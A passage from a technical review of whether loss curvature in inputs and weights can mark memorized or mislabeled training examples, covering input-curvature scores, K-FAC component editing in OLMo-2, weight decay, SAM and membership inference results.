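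Curvature measured only at the end of training is therefore a poor marker, as the similarity to Feldman and Zhang's memorization scores on CIFAR-100 shows:

| When curvature is measured | Similarity without weight decay | Similarity with weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| End of training only | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Average over all epochs | 0.73 | 0.82 |

The measure here is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional. When all the scores are positive, it can be high even if the marker ranks images badly. Three images with memorization scores of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 and curvatures of 3, 2 and 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.89, although curvature ranks them in reverse order. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025) also report ordinary correlations in *Towards Memorization Estimation*. On CIFAR-100 with a different network, averaged curvature had a cosine similarity of 0.69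 to the memorization scores but a correlation of 0.49. Among the 5,000 most memorized images, the cosine similarity was 0.87 and the correlation was 0.16. So averaged curvature distinguishes memorized images from the rest moderately well, but it ranks the most memorized ones poorly.

Memorization persisted as curvature fell. Garg and colleagues ran a membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether an image was in the training data, on networks saved at different epochs. Its AUROC rose from 0.57 at epoch 19, when curvature peaked, to 0.83 at epoch 200, so training images became easier to identify while the loss around them flattened. Ordinary training thus weakens this marker roughly as flattening methods should under the erasure argument, and weight decay, which is supposed to be one of those methods, slows the weakening.

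Some of the signal remains. In a 2023 version of the paper, Garg and colleagues report that the 5,000 most memorized images had higher average curvature than the full training set in every epoch. But the scores of individual images stopped tracking memorization closely. A developer who wants the better marker has to record curvature during training, because nobody can reconstruct it from the finished weights alone.

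### Finding planted wrong labels

To test the marker on known errors, Garg and colleagues changed between 1% and 10% of the labels in a dataset to other classes at random, trained a network, and sorted the images by averaged curvature. The table gives the AUROC for separating the relabeled images from the rest. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

| Dataset and share of wrong labels | Curvature | Low confidence | Confident Learning | Second-split forgetting | Curvature and forgetting combined |
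|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1% | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.999 | – |
| MNIST, 10% | 0.999 | 0.961 | 0.989 | 0.995 | – |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 0.974 | 0.842 | 0.924 | 0.945 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 0.929 | 0.815 | 0.934 | 0.900 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-100, 1% | 0.909 | 0.850 | 0.831 | 0.948 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 0.843 | 0.834 | 0.846 | 0.910 | 0.919 |

Confident Learning trains a network on part of the data and looks for labels in the rest that disagree with the network's predictions. Second-split forgetting trains a network on half of the data, continues training on the other half, and measures how soon the network forgets each example from the first half.

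Curvature was better than the network's own confidence at finding wrong labels in every comparison, so it adds information beyond the network's output. But Confident Learning was slightly better than curvature at 10% label noise on both CIFAR datasets, although the paper says curvature outperformed it throughout, and second-split forgetting did best at every noise level on CIFAR-100. Garg and colleagues recommend using curvature alongside other checks and don't claim it is the best detector of wrong labels.

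High curvature also picks out images that are merely unusual or ambiguous, so a person still has to check the flagged images. In unaltered datasets, the images with the highest scores included digits that could be a 4 or a 9, odd-looking handbags, and a photograph of both red wine and a corkscrew from ImageNet, a much larger dataset with about 1.3 million training images.

When Ravikumar and colleagues repeated the test in 2025, curvature did better. Its AUROC at 10% wrong labels was 0.982 on CIFAR-10 and 0.989 on CIFAR-100, where Garg and colleagues had found 0.843. Ravikumar and colleagues trained their networks for 200 epochs instead of 300 and used a different learning-rate schedule, which may explain part of the gap. Both tests used the same method with the same h and n, so a gap this large is a reason to give little weight to differences in the second decimal place.

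The 2025 experiments also compared curvature with a simpler score, the sum of an image's loss over all of training. It reached 0.987 and 0.990 in the same two tests. Training produces these losses anyway, while computing curvature with ten nudges multiplied the total computation by about 14. The sum works because a network learns typical images early and odd ones late. For example, the loss on an easy photograph of a peacock drops almost at once, while the loss on a hard one stays high for many epochs. *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* proposes another score, based on gradients, which takes about 1/140 of the computation of input curvature and also detects mislabeled images very well.

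Much of the signal in averaged curvature therefore seems to reflect when the network learned an example. If a flattening method removed this information from the curvature but did not change the order in which the network learned examples, a developer could still get it from the loss.

### Weight decay and the conflicting duplicates

Both teams used a weight decay of 0.0001 in their tests with wrong labels, so the marker works with at least this mild flattening method. Neither team reports the AUROC without decay. The only direct comparison is on unaltered data, where averaged curvature was closer to the memorization scores with decay than without it (0.82 against 0.73 on CIFAR-100, and 0.72 against 0.66 on ImageNet).

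Curvature matches Feldman and Zhang's scores better with weight decay partly because both measures then miss the same errors. Garg and colleagues looked at the images and found that, without decay, 36 of the 60 highest-curvature images in CIFAR-100 were duplicates with conflicting labels, such as one picture labeled both "girl" and "baby". In ImageNet, 45 of the top 100 were. With decay, only a few of the highest-curvature images were such duplicates. Feldman and Zhang's scores also miss these duplicates.

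Garg and colleagues suggest that decay deterred the network from memorizing the duplicates, which would be harmless, but their own accuracy figures are evidence against this. A ResNet18 whose similarity scores match those of the run with decay reached 99.99% training accuracy on CIFAR-100. Allowing for rounding, it misclassified at most seven of the 50,000 images. Even if all seven were duplicates, it reproduced the labels of at least 29 of the 36. (Most of these pairs must differ slightly in their pixels, since a network cannot give different answers to identical inputs.) Reproducing such a label more or less requires memorizing it, because a network trained without the image would still have trained on its twin and would give the twin's label.

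So weight decay probably hid these errors more than it prevented them. It plausibly affects such errors in particular because a network that gives different answers to two almost identical images must change its output steeply over a tiny distance. That takes large weights, which decay penalizes. The flattening would then act most strongly on the bad examples, as the third premise of the erasure argument requires.

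However, the top 60 of 50,000 images are only 0.12% of the dataset, so an image can drop out of that group and still rank high. Ravikumar and colleagues added 250 duplicates to each dataset and trained with decay, and curvature still detected them with an AUROC of 0.964 on CIFAR-100 and 0.954 on CIFAR-10. These duplicates presumably had conflicting labels, since copies with the same label do not have high curvature. An auditor who checks only the top 60 images would miss errors that still rank far above ordinary images.

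Switching to another marker does not always help with errors of this kind. When Garg and colleagues ran a test with 250 added duplicates, 80 of the duplicates were among the 100 images with the highest curvature. None were in the top 100 by second-split forgetting, which detects random wrong labels on CIFAR-100 better than curvature does.

This evidence comes from several training runs and would be easy to improve. Someone could train one network with decay and one without, check which of the conflicting labels each has learned, and compare the curvature ranks of the same images in both.

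### What the theory guarantees

A theorem could in principle rule out harmful erasure, by showing that a network cannot memorize an example without high curvature around it. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, come close to this form. They prove that, with high probability, for a training set S and its i-th example,

memorization score of i ≤ (1/L) × (expected input curvature at i after training on S without i) + c,

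where L is the largest possible loss.

The proof assumes that the dataset contains a near neighbor of the example. It expands the loss around the example to bound the loss at the neighbor. Averaging over displacements that average to zero removes the slope term, leaving the curvature term and a small remainder. Assumptions about training stability and generalization then bound the difference in loss between networks trained with and without the example. For a bounded loss, that difference is a multiple of the memorization score.

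If c were close to zero, an example with low curvature could not have a high memorization score. But c contains the term (4m − 1)γ/L, where m is the number of training examples and γ limits the gap between the training loss and the loss on new data. With m = 50,000, this term alone exceeds 1 unless γ is below about five millionths of L. Memorization scores never exceed 1, so above that threshold the bound does not limit them. Real networks are far from meeting this condition. For example, the ResNet18 with 99.99% training accuracy classified 75% of the test images correctly.

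The theorem also uses the curvature of a network that never trained on the example. That network has not fitted the label, so saturation has not flattened the loss at that example. A monitor measures curvature in the network that did train on the example, where saturation may have flattened the loss.

To test the theorem, Ravikumar and colleagues trained 1,000 networks on CIFAR-100 and 100 on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the data. They averaged each image's end-of-training curvature over the networks, sorted the images into 50 bins by memorization score, and plotted the highest curvature in each bin. The points lay close to a straight line but departed from it at both ends, more so for ImageNet. This supports the general trend, but the highest curvature in a bin can be far from that of a typical image. About 30% of the networks had also never seen a given image, which helps to explain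 why curvature at the end of training worked here when it failed for a single network. The theorem also concerns the Hessian trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues, while the experiment measured the sum of their squares and treated the two as proportional. In general they are not. For example, eigenvalues of 3 and 1 have the same sum as 2 and 2, but their squares add up to 10 and 8.

The same paper has an example of training that reduces both curvature and memorization. Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing any one training example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, so no memorization score can exceed 1 − e^(−ε), which is 0.63 for ε = 1 and 0.99 for ε = 5. When the team trained private networks with different values of ε, stricter privacy gave lower average input curvature. In a separate set of 240 private networks, it also gave lower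 memorization scores for the 500 most memorized images in CIFAR-100. Private training shows that input curvature can be low because there is less memorization to detect, although it is not a flattening method in the usual sense.

### Training images and unseen images

Curvature means something different when comparing training images with unseen ones. Ravikumar, Soufleri and Roy found in *Curvature Clues* that unseen images have higher input curvature on average. Training directly pushes the network towards certainty only on the images it trains on. Garg and colleagues had earlier found that the average curvature of validation images kept rising during training after that of the training images had begun to fall.

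*Curvature Clues* turns this difference into a membership inference attack. The attacker trains 64 networks of their own, some with the target image and some without, and learns what curvature to expect in each case. To measure curvature without access to the weights, the attacker queries the loss at four points around the image and combines the answers:

[L(x + hv + hu) − L(x − hv + hu) − L(x + hv − hu) + L(x − hv − hu)] / 4h²,

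where u and v are random directions. The attack had an AUROC of 0.935 on CIFAR-100, 0.775 on ImageNet and 0.688 on CIFAR-10. The best earlier attacks in the comparison scored 0.909, 0.765 and 0.673. The paper's theory predicts that curvature beats confidence once the training set is large enough. That prediction compares two upper bounds and assumes both are tight, but the experiments agreed with it: the better version of the attack overtook its rivals when the training set exceeded about 5,000 images.

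A memorized error has higher curvature than most other training images, but probably lower curvature than it would have if the network had never trained on it. What high curvature indicates therefore depends on which images a monitor compares. If someone mixed new images into an audit of the training set, many of them would rank near the top by curvature even though their labels were correct.

For diffusion models, the evidence on single images conflicts. Sule and colleagues found that curvature could not predict how often a model copied a given face, although the same split between training and validation curvature appeared as copying accelerated. *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness of Probability Landscapes* (2024) reports that Hessian eigenvalues separate memorized images from others, in tests that included MNIST and the image generator Stable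 Diffusion. Sule and colleagues use the curvature of the training loss, while the 2024 paper uses the curvature of the probability the model assigns to images. The 2024 paper's task is also easier, because it involves telling copied images from uncopied ones rather than predicting how often a model copies each.

### From flat weights to flat inputs

The first layer of a network ties curvature in the weights to curvature in the inputs, because the weights there multiply the input directly. Write a = W₁x for the output of a fully connected first layer before its rectifiers, and D for the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to a. The chain rule gives an input Hessian of W₁ᵀDW₁, while the trace of the Hessian for the weights W₁ is ‖x‖² times the trace of D. If D has no negative eigenvalues, as is true within each linear piece of a rectifier network, then

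input Hessian trace ≤ ‖W₁‖² × (Hessian trace for W₁) / ‖x‖².

In the one-weight example from the first section, w was 2, x was 10, and the curvature in the weight was 100. The right-hand side is therefore 4 × 100 / 100 = 4, which equals the curvature in the input. The product of squared weights and Hessian trace is also the simple version of relative flatness, so rescaling whole layers cannot lower this bound.

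Flattening the first layer in this sense therefore limits how sharp the loss can be in the inputs. It may not lower the curvature that a monitor measures, because that curvature can already be far below the limit and a flattening method may mostly flatten other layers. The inequality also applies to each image separately, so training that lowers the average over the dataset could leave a few memorized images as sharp as before. Ravikumar and colleagues prove a related inequality for slopes, in which the gradient with respect to the inputs is at most a constant times the gradient with respect to the weights. This explains why training reduces the slope around training images even though it optimizes only the weights, but it does not cover curvature.

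Saturation links flatness in the weights to flatness in the inputs more directly. The factor p(1 − p) multiplies both the curvature in the weights and the curvature in the inputs. When SAM flattens the loss in the weights by making predictions more extreme, which Singh and colleagues found to be its main effect in language models, it should also flatten the loss in the inputs. SAM also changes how the network's function depends on its weights, but that change need not flatten the loss in the inputs.

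Poschl (2025), in *The Curvature Rate λ*, measured how sharp the loss is with respect to the input in networks trained with SAM. The quantity λ describes how quickly the derivatives of the loss with respect to the input grow from one order to the next. A λ of −2.3 means that each derivative is about a tenth the size of the one before. On MNIST, networks trained with SAM had values between −2.29 and −2.65 for three pairs of easily confused digits. Networks trained with a penalty on the input derivatives reached −3.28 to −3.71, with about the same accuracy. The comparison did not include an ordinary network, but networks with little or no penalty scored around −2.6 in a separate experiment, so these results show no sign that SAM made the loss flatter with respect to the input.

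The result is limited evidence about Garg and colleagues' marker, because λ measures how fast successive derivatives grow, not how large they are. Derivatives of size 100, 10 and 1 have the same λ as derivatives of size 1, 0.1 and 0.01, so SAM could have cut the curvature a hundredfold without changing λ. Poschl also measured λ on test images, not on memorized ones. The relation between λ and label noise varies by task. On a toy problem with two interlocking crescents and 30% wrong labels, λ kept rising as the network overfitted, while on MNIST it fell from about −3.0 with clean labels to −4.5 with 40% wrong ones.

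The decisive test would be to measure Garg and colleagues' score in a network trained with SAM, separately for clean images and for wrong labels that the network has learned. The result could depend on when SAM is applied. SAM can do most of its flattening even if it is used only in the last few epochs, and five epochs out of 300 contribute less than 2% of the terms in the averaged score. In that case, a developer who recorded curvature from the start of training would keep nearly all of the marker, while one who measured only the finished network would see the full effect of SAM on top of the saturation already there.

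## Curvature averaged over a dataset: why memorization appears in flat directions

Garg and colleagues measured curvature one image at a time and found that memorized images had high curvature. Curvature can also be measured on the loss averaged over many examples, to find which directions in the weights are sharp and which are flat. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this for language models and image classifiers in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, and found memorization in the flat directions. A monitor built on this finding would look for activity in those directions, so training for flat minima need not harm it and might help.

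### How averaging reverses the relationship

Suppose a network has memorized 100 examples. The loss on each example has a curvature of 100 in a private direction, one that affects no other example, and a curvature of 5 in a direction that all the examples share. The average loss over the dataset has a curvature of 100/100 = 1 in each private direction, because the other 99 examples contribute nothing, and still has a curvature of 5 in the shared direction. The loss on each example is 20 times sharper in its private direction than in the shared one, but the average loss is five times sharper in the shared direction.

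Averaging divides the curvature in each private direction by roughly the number of examples, as Bernstein and colleagues describe. Merullo and colleagues write that the private directions "largely cancel in the average", which is not quite right because the matrix they average has no negative curvature. The total curvature does not shrink. The Hessian trace of the average loss is 105, the same as for any single example, and memorization still supplies 100 of those 105 units, with a curvature of 1 in each of 100 private directions.

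The reversal also depends on the memorized content being rare. If six of the 100 examples were copies of one text, the direction private to that text would have an average curvature of 6 and rank above the shared direction.

### Estimating the average curvature with K-FAC

To rank the directions in a real network, Merullo and colleagues used K-FAC, an approximation that Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training. For each weight matrix W, it works as follows:

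1. Run a sample of training data through the network. Record the activations a that enter W and the gradient g of the loss with respect to the values that leave it.
2. Average aaᵀ over the sample to get a matrix A, and average ggᵀ to get a matrix G. These are the second-moment matrices of the activations and the gradients.
3. Find the eigenvectors vⱼ of A, with eigenvalues μⱼ, and the eigenvectors uᵢ of G, with eigenvalues λᵢ.
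4. Combine each pair into a weight component uᵢvⱼᵀ, which has the same shape as W, and rank the components by λᵢμⱼ, their estimated curvature.

If A has eigenvalues 4 and 1 and G has eigenvalues 3 and 0.5, the four components have curvatures of 12, 3, 2 and 0.5. Merullo and colleagues used about 20 million tokens for the language models. They computed the loss against labels drawn from the model's own predictions, so the method needs no labeled data.

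K-FAC saves a lot of memory. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature matrix has a trillion entries, while A and G have two million between them. *CrispEdit* (2026), which uses K-FAC to edit language models, reports that in general the number of entries falls from d²ᵢₙd²ₒᵤₜ to d²ᵢₙ + d²ₒᵤₜ, up to a constant.

K-FAC assumes, as *AI Engram* (2026) states, that different layers do not interact and that within a layer the activations are independent of the output gradients. The second assumption fits memorization poorly. If 100 examples each have their own activation direction and their own gradient direction, all of unit length, the exact average curvature in each example's private direction is 1/100. K-FAC averages the activations and gradients separately, so it gives 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000. A direction that all the examples share would have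 a curvature of 1 under both calculations. K-FAC can therefore make private directions look much flatter than they are.

The reversal does not depend on K-FAC. Bernstein and colleagues computed the exact matrix for each layer of a small image classifier. They trained it on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, which the network could only memorize. When they kept only the 45 or so sharpest directions of the first layer, accuracy on real photographs stayed near its maximum, but the network classified fewer than 30% of the noise images correctly.

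### Which components respond to memorized text

Merullo and colleagues counted a passage as memorized if the model, given 64 tokens of it, reproduced the next 48 exactly. They then ranked components by curvature, grouped them into bands, and compared how strongly memorized and ordinary text activated each band. In layer 22 of OLMo-2 7B, the flattest half of the components responded 23.1% more to memorized text, and the sharpest tenth responded 26% more to ordinary text. Across the bands in between, the response shifted consistently toward ordinary text as curvature increased. The bands showed no such consistent order when components were ranked by singular value, which measures a component's size in the weight matrix without using the data.

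These are differences between group averages, and the paper gives no AUROC for individual passages. A 23% difference in means is compatible with either a good detector or a poor one, depending on how much passages vary within each group. The two groups may also differ in more than memorization. The memorized passages printed in the paper include lists of HTML tags, a table of Spanish verbs and website boilerplate, which would probably activate unusual components even in a model that had not memorized them.

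This problem doesn't arise with the image classifiers. Merullo and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on ImageNet with random labels on 10% of the images. The mislabeled images are ordinary photographs, yet the sharpest tenth of the last layer's components responded more than twice as strongly to correctly labeled images as to mislabeled ones.

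### Removing the flat components

Merullo and colleagues removed the flat components to test whether a model needs them to recite anything, since activity alone does not show this. In three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, they kept just enough of the sharpest components to account for at least 60% of the total curvature and set the rest to zero. In the example with curvatures of 12, 3, 2 and 0.5, this rule would keep only the first component, which has 69% of the total.

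They tested the edited model on memorized passages from the pretraining data and on famous quotations. They compared the K-FAC edit with two others. One removed components with small singular values, and the other, BalancedSubnet, used a list of passages to forget and learned which weights to switch off. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Edit to OLMo-2 7B | Pretraining passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
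|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

The K-FAC edit worked on quotations not used to choose its settings, which suggests that memorized passages share a region of the curvature ranking. But on the 7B model, the singular-value edit did about as well without using curvature, so the editing results there are weak evidence that curvature in particular identifies memorization. Curvature made more difference in the 1B model, where 27.7% of quotations survived the K-FAC edit and 39.6% survived the singular-value edit.

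In the vision transformer, both edits cut the share of random labels that the model reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%, but the K-FAC edit left the model more accurate. After that edit, the model gave the true label for 66.5% of the mislabeled images, up from 10.5%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The singular-value edit reached 58.9% and 67.8% on the same two measures. Evidently, the model could still predict the true labels, but the flat components had been overriding them.

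The edits suppress recitation without necessarily erasing what the model stored. When Merullo and colleagues shifted the position of the prompts, the K-FAC model's average stretch of exact recitation rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They also expect memorized text to resurface after further training.

### Arithmetic and rare facts in the same directions

The flat components also carry useful abilities. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the K-FAC edit lowered the 7B model's score from 0.675 to 0.447. The edit seems to damage mainly calculation. In one problem about flocks of sheep, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original and arrived at 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the sum as 220 instead of 260. Accuracy on multistep arithmetic fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, while accuracy on Boolean logic rose from 76.4% to 81.2%.

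Questions about facts show a similar split. The score on PopQA, where the model has to answer from memory, fell from 0.807 to 0.598, while the score on a test that supplies the relevant fact with the question barely changed (0.888 to 0.894). Common facts, such as the largest city in a country, mostly survived, but accuracy on the names of companies' chief executives, among the rarest facts in the test, fell by 78% relative to the original model. The averaging argument predicts this, since many training examples support a common fact and raise its average curvature. The same may be true of repeated text. In the printed samples, the edited 7B model still continues the preamble to the US Constitution correctly, but no longer does so for the witches' chant from *Macbeth*, which is also well known.

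Bernstein and colleagues analyze a linear model that shows why useful features can get mixed up with memorized noise. The model has some features that predict the true answer and d noise features, each with variance 1, that it can use only to memorize wrong labels. With m effective training examples, a useful feature stands out from the noise in the curvature ranking only if its variance is greater than

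1 + √(d/m).

With 100 noise features and 400 examples, the threshold is 1.5. A real feature with a variance of 1.3 would be hard to distinguish from the noise, and removing the flat directions would remove much of it. With 10,000 examples, the threshold falls to 1.1, and the feature would be distinguishable. Arithmetic in a language model may be a weak feature of this kind, but nobody has tested that.

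Because of this overlap, a monitor that flagged heavy use of flat directions would raise false alarms, flagging a correct sum or an obscure but true fact along with a recited passage. Model editing could cause more false alarms, because *CrispEdit* and *CurvDelta* (2026) both deliberately write new information into low-curvature directions, where changes disturb the model's other abilities least. In *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, Goodfire, the company where Merullo and colleagues did this work, describes its own edit as potentially "heavy-handed" and warns that it might miss some memorized examples.

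### Are single memorized examples really sharp in private directions?

The averaging argument starts from the claim that the loss on a single memorized example has high curvature in the weights. Merullo and colleagues did not measure this, but cite Garg and colleagues and Ravikumar and colleagues, who measured curvature in the inputs. They add in a footnote that the distinction "isn't important for this point". The distinction matters here because curvature in the inputs need not match curvature in the weights. Garg and colleagues also found that the curvature for a single image was a poor guide to memorization by the end of training, which is when K-FAC measures curvature.

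Saturation could also explain the flatness. K-FAC draws its labels from the model's predictions, so the gradients in G are tiny wherever the model puts nearly all its probability on one token, as it does on memorized text. Such text could therefore contribute little to the average even if it shared its directions with other text.

Bernstein and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for private directions. They computed the curvature matrix from one image, removed that image's sharpest directions from the network, and retested it. Noise images lost their memorized labels more often than real photographs lost their correct ones. Mislabeled photographs went back to their true class more often than they kept the wrong label. The removal had little effect on other images. After nine directions belonging to one mislabeled photograph were removed, the network still gave the wrong training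 labels for 99.8% of the mislabeled photographs as a group. Removing nine directions for one noise image affected the other noise images more, cutting accuracy on the whole set from 100% to 75.6%.

However, private directions do not guarantee a usable ranking by curvature. Bernstein and colleagues also measured how much each image contributes to each direction of the first layer. Real photographs dominated the sharpest directions and noise images the flattest. But in a network trained with 10% wrong labels, mislabeled and correctly labeled photographs contributed in the same ratio from the sharpest directions to the flattest. The noise images may therefore have separated cleanly in the first experiment partly because they look so unlike photographs. Mislabeled photographs are harder to separate, and they are more relevant to a monitor meant to detect memorized errors.

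The separation is clearer when the matrix is computed only from correctly labeled images, so a developer would also need a set of examples with trusted labels. That requirement is reasonable for photographs but harder to meet for trillions of tokens of web text.

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) offer indirect support from language models in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. They studied Pythia, a family of open models with public training data and checkpoints, and compared the gradient of each memorized passage with the weight updates that other training data produced. For memorized passages that occurred at most five times in the data, the two were on average close to perpendicular, so later training did little to overwrite them. For passages that occurred more often, training on other data weakened the memory and repetition restored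 it. Rare memories thus seem to occupy directions that other data barely affect, unlike frequent ones. But the gradients of rare passages that the models had *not* memorized were also close to perpendicular to these updates, so this property cannot identify memorization by itself. The study also measured gradients rather than curvature.

### The weight-decay sweep

Merullo and colleagues also tested how weight decay, a flattening method, affects their marker. They trained vision transformers with weight decay between 0.05 and 0.6, keeping the 10% label noise, 300 epochs and other settings the same. The difference in how the sharp and flat components responded to mislabeled and clean images tended to grow as weight decay increased, with a jump at around 0.3, the value in the standard training recipe. The same trend was weaker when components were ranked by singular value.

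Here, stronger regularization was associated with a wider gap between bad cases and ordinary ones. This counts against the third premise of the erasure argument, that flattening closes the gap.

A simple calculation suggests a reason. Suppose the loss along one direction is ½h(w − w\*)², where w\* is the weight that fits the data best, and the decay penalty is ½γw². The total is lowest at

w = w\* × h/(h + γ).

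With γ = 0.1, a direction with curvature h = 5 keeps 98% of its preferred weight and one with h = 1 keeps 91%. Raising γ to 1 lowers these shares to 83% and 50%. Stronger decay shrinks the weights in flat directions most, so only content that the training data strongly reinforce should remain there. This could make the flat components more specialized, but it should also reduce memorization.

The sweep results do not include how many wrong labels each network had learned, so the marker may have become clearer while the errors became fewer. They also do not include overall curvature, and weight decay raised curvature in Granziol's experiments, so the networks with more decay may not have been flatter. The sweep covers only one regularizer, applied to label noise in one type of image classifier. Bernstein and colleagues used a single decay value throughout.

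The effect may not carry over to language models. In Pythia, Eichin and colleagues found that weight decay worked against memorization of passages that occurred often in the data, while its effect on rare passages nearly disappeared in the second half of training. The effect on frequent passages was weaker in larger models, and in the largest ones weight decay slightly favored memorization on average. If weight decay barely affects memorization of rare passages in a large model, it may have little effect on the marker.

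### What SAM might do to this marker

Nobody appears to have tested this marker on a network trained with SAM. The example with 100 memorized examples at least shows what the answer depends on:

| Change to the network | Average curvature, private directions | Average curvature, shared direction | Hessian trace | Top eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 | 105 | 5 |
| All curvature multiplied by 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 31.5 | 1.5 |
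| Private curvature halved | 0.5 | 5 | 55 | 5 |
| Shared curvature cut by 90% | 1 | 0.5 | 100.5 | 1 |

Flattening every direction equally or rescaling a whole layer doesn't affect the marker, because it uses only the order of the components and their share of the total. Flattening the private directions, which should concern anyone who monitors single examples, widens the gap between them and the shared direction. The marker fails only in the last row, where flattening reduces the shared direction's curvature below that of the private ones.

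SAM's batch size could therefore affect the two kinds of monitor in opposite ways. SAM is thought to reduce the trace when it uses one example per step, and nearly all of the trace here comes from the private directions. When it uses the whole dataset, it is thought to reduce the top eigenvalue, which belongs to the shared direction. The small groups of examples used in practice would then threaten monitors of single examples more than monitors of averaged curvature. Real networks have many partly shared directions, so this is a guess about tendencies.

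The models for a proper test already exist. Watts and colleagues trained the same 1-billion-weight OLMo-2 checkpoint with and without SAM, and Merullo and colleagues edited a model of the same size. In Watts and colleagues' smaller models, SAM lowered curvature along the directions in which fine-tuning moved the weights, and random noise in the weights did less damage, as expected from a lower trace. They did not look at memorization. The checkpoint had been trained on 4 trillion tokens before SAM began, so it had presumably memorized many passages by then. Someone could collect the passages that both versions still recite, run K-FAC on each version, and compare how strongly the flat components respond to those passages. A weaker response in the SAM version would be harmful erasure, since that version can still recite the passages.

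## Do models at flat minima memorize less?

The fourth premise of the erasure argument is that networks at flat minima still memorize errors, so the argument fails if they don't. Kim, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) studied a related question in *Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization* and found that flatter networks reveal more about their training data than sharper ones do.

### Membership inference at three levels of sharpness

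Kim and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 with SAM, with ordinary SGD, and with an objective designed to find sharp minima. They ran membership inference attacks on each network. In the simplest attack, the attacker predicts that an image was in the training data if the network's highest predicted probability exceeds a threshold, which the attacker sets using images whose membership is known. The accuracies below are for the remaining images, where random guessing would give 50%.

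| Training method | Hessian trace | Test accuracy | Accuracy of the confidence attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp-seeking | 1,557 | 76.1% | 59.7% |
| Ordinary SGD | 308 | 80.3% | 77.2% |
| SAM | 84 | 81.6% | 79.1% |

The flattest network was the most accurate on new images and the easiest to attack. Attack accuracy was 79.2% for both ASAM and GSAM, two variants of SAM, and almost the same for SAM itself. A network can generalize well and still leak membership because the attack uses confidence as well as correctness. For example, training on a photograph might raise the probability a network gives the correct label from 0.8 to 0.99. If the network would have classified the photograph correctly anyway, test accuracy does not change, but the attacker still learns something from the higher confidence.

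A stronger attack, the likelihood-ratio attack, is calibrated separately for each image. Kim and colleagues trained 256 networks, each on a random half of the data, and attacked one of them using the others as references. For each image, the attacker fits one bell curve to the scores from reference networks that trained on it and another to the scores from those that did not, then checks which curve better fits the target network's score. The table gives the AUROC and the share of members the attack catches when it wrongly flags only 0.1% of non-members. Purchase-100 contains shopping records and Texas-100 contains hospital records.

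| Dataset | AUROC, SGD | AUROC, SAM | Members caught, SGD | Members caught, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.926 | 0.937 | 27.0% | 31.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.730 | 0.764 | 8.8% | 12.5% |
| Purchase-100 | 0.689 | 0.702 | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Texas-100 | 0.808 | 0.816 | 6.9% | 8.2% |

The differences are modest, but attacks nearly always identify more members when the model is trained with SAM than with SGD. One of the few exceptions was another attack on Texas-100, which identified 2.9% of members with SGD and 2.8% with SAM.

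The Hessian traces are for CIFAR-100 only, so we can only assume that SAM also produced flatter networks on the other datasets. SAM does not always make networks flatter. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) found that regularizers, including SAM combined with weight decay or data augmentation, made a language model sharper in experiments on a small dataset of generated names.

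The sharp-seeking network is weaker evidence than the large gap in attack accuracy suggests. Its objective is the ordinary loss minus β times the highest loss within a distance ρ, with β = 0.68 and ρ = 0.01 on CIFAR-100. For a small radius, the highest nearby loss is about L + ρ‖∇L‖, where ∇L is the gradient, so the objective is roughly

0.32L − 0.0068‖∇L‖.

Minimizing this objective favors a large gradient, but a network that is almost certain of its training labels has almost no gradient. The objective may therefore have kept the network from becoming certain about its training images. That would hide members from a confidence attack regardless of curvature, and would also raise the Hessian trace because the network would be less saturated. The comparison between SAM and SGD does not have this problem, but the difference is only two percentage points.

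### Rare tigers and noisy tigers

Kim and colleagues offer two explanations for why SAM leaks more. The first is that SAM memorizes more rare but valid examples. They computed memorization scores for SAM on CIFAR-100 and compared them with Feldman and Zhang's published scores for ordinary training. Fewer images scored near zero under SAM, and the extra memorization was spread over the rest of the range instead of concentrated near 1, where Kim and colleagues expect pure noise.

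In the tiger class, for example, SAM memorized pictures of tigers in water, groups of tigers and close-ups of tigers' heads more than SGD did. Both methods strongly memorized a picture of a tiger with shiny paws against a black background, which is little help in recognizing other tigers.

Kim and colleagues tested whether this memorization is useful by measuring how much each training image influenced the prediction on each test image. Predictions on some test images, such as one of a white tiger, depended heavily on a few training images, while predictions on others did not depend on any single one. SAM's advantage in test accuracy came mostly from the first group, and SGD did very slightly better on the second. This fits the idea that SAM makes more use of unusual examples.

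However, SAM probably does not memorize more overall. Averaged over the dataset, the memorization score is training accuracy minus accuracy on unseen images. If both methods fit nearly all their training images, the one with better test accuracy must have the lower average score. With the test accuracies in the first table, the averages would be about 0.18 for SAM and 0.20 for SGD. For SAM to memorize more on average, it would also have to fit more of the training labels than SGD does. Feldman and Zhang trained the networks used for the SGD scores, so other differences between the two sets of networks may also have shifted the scores.

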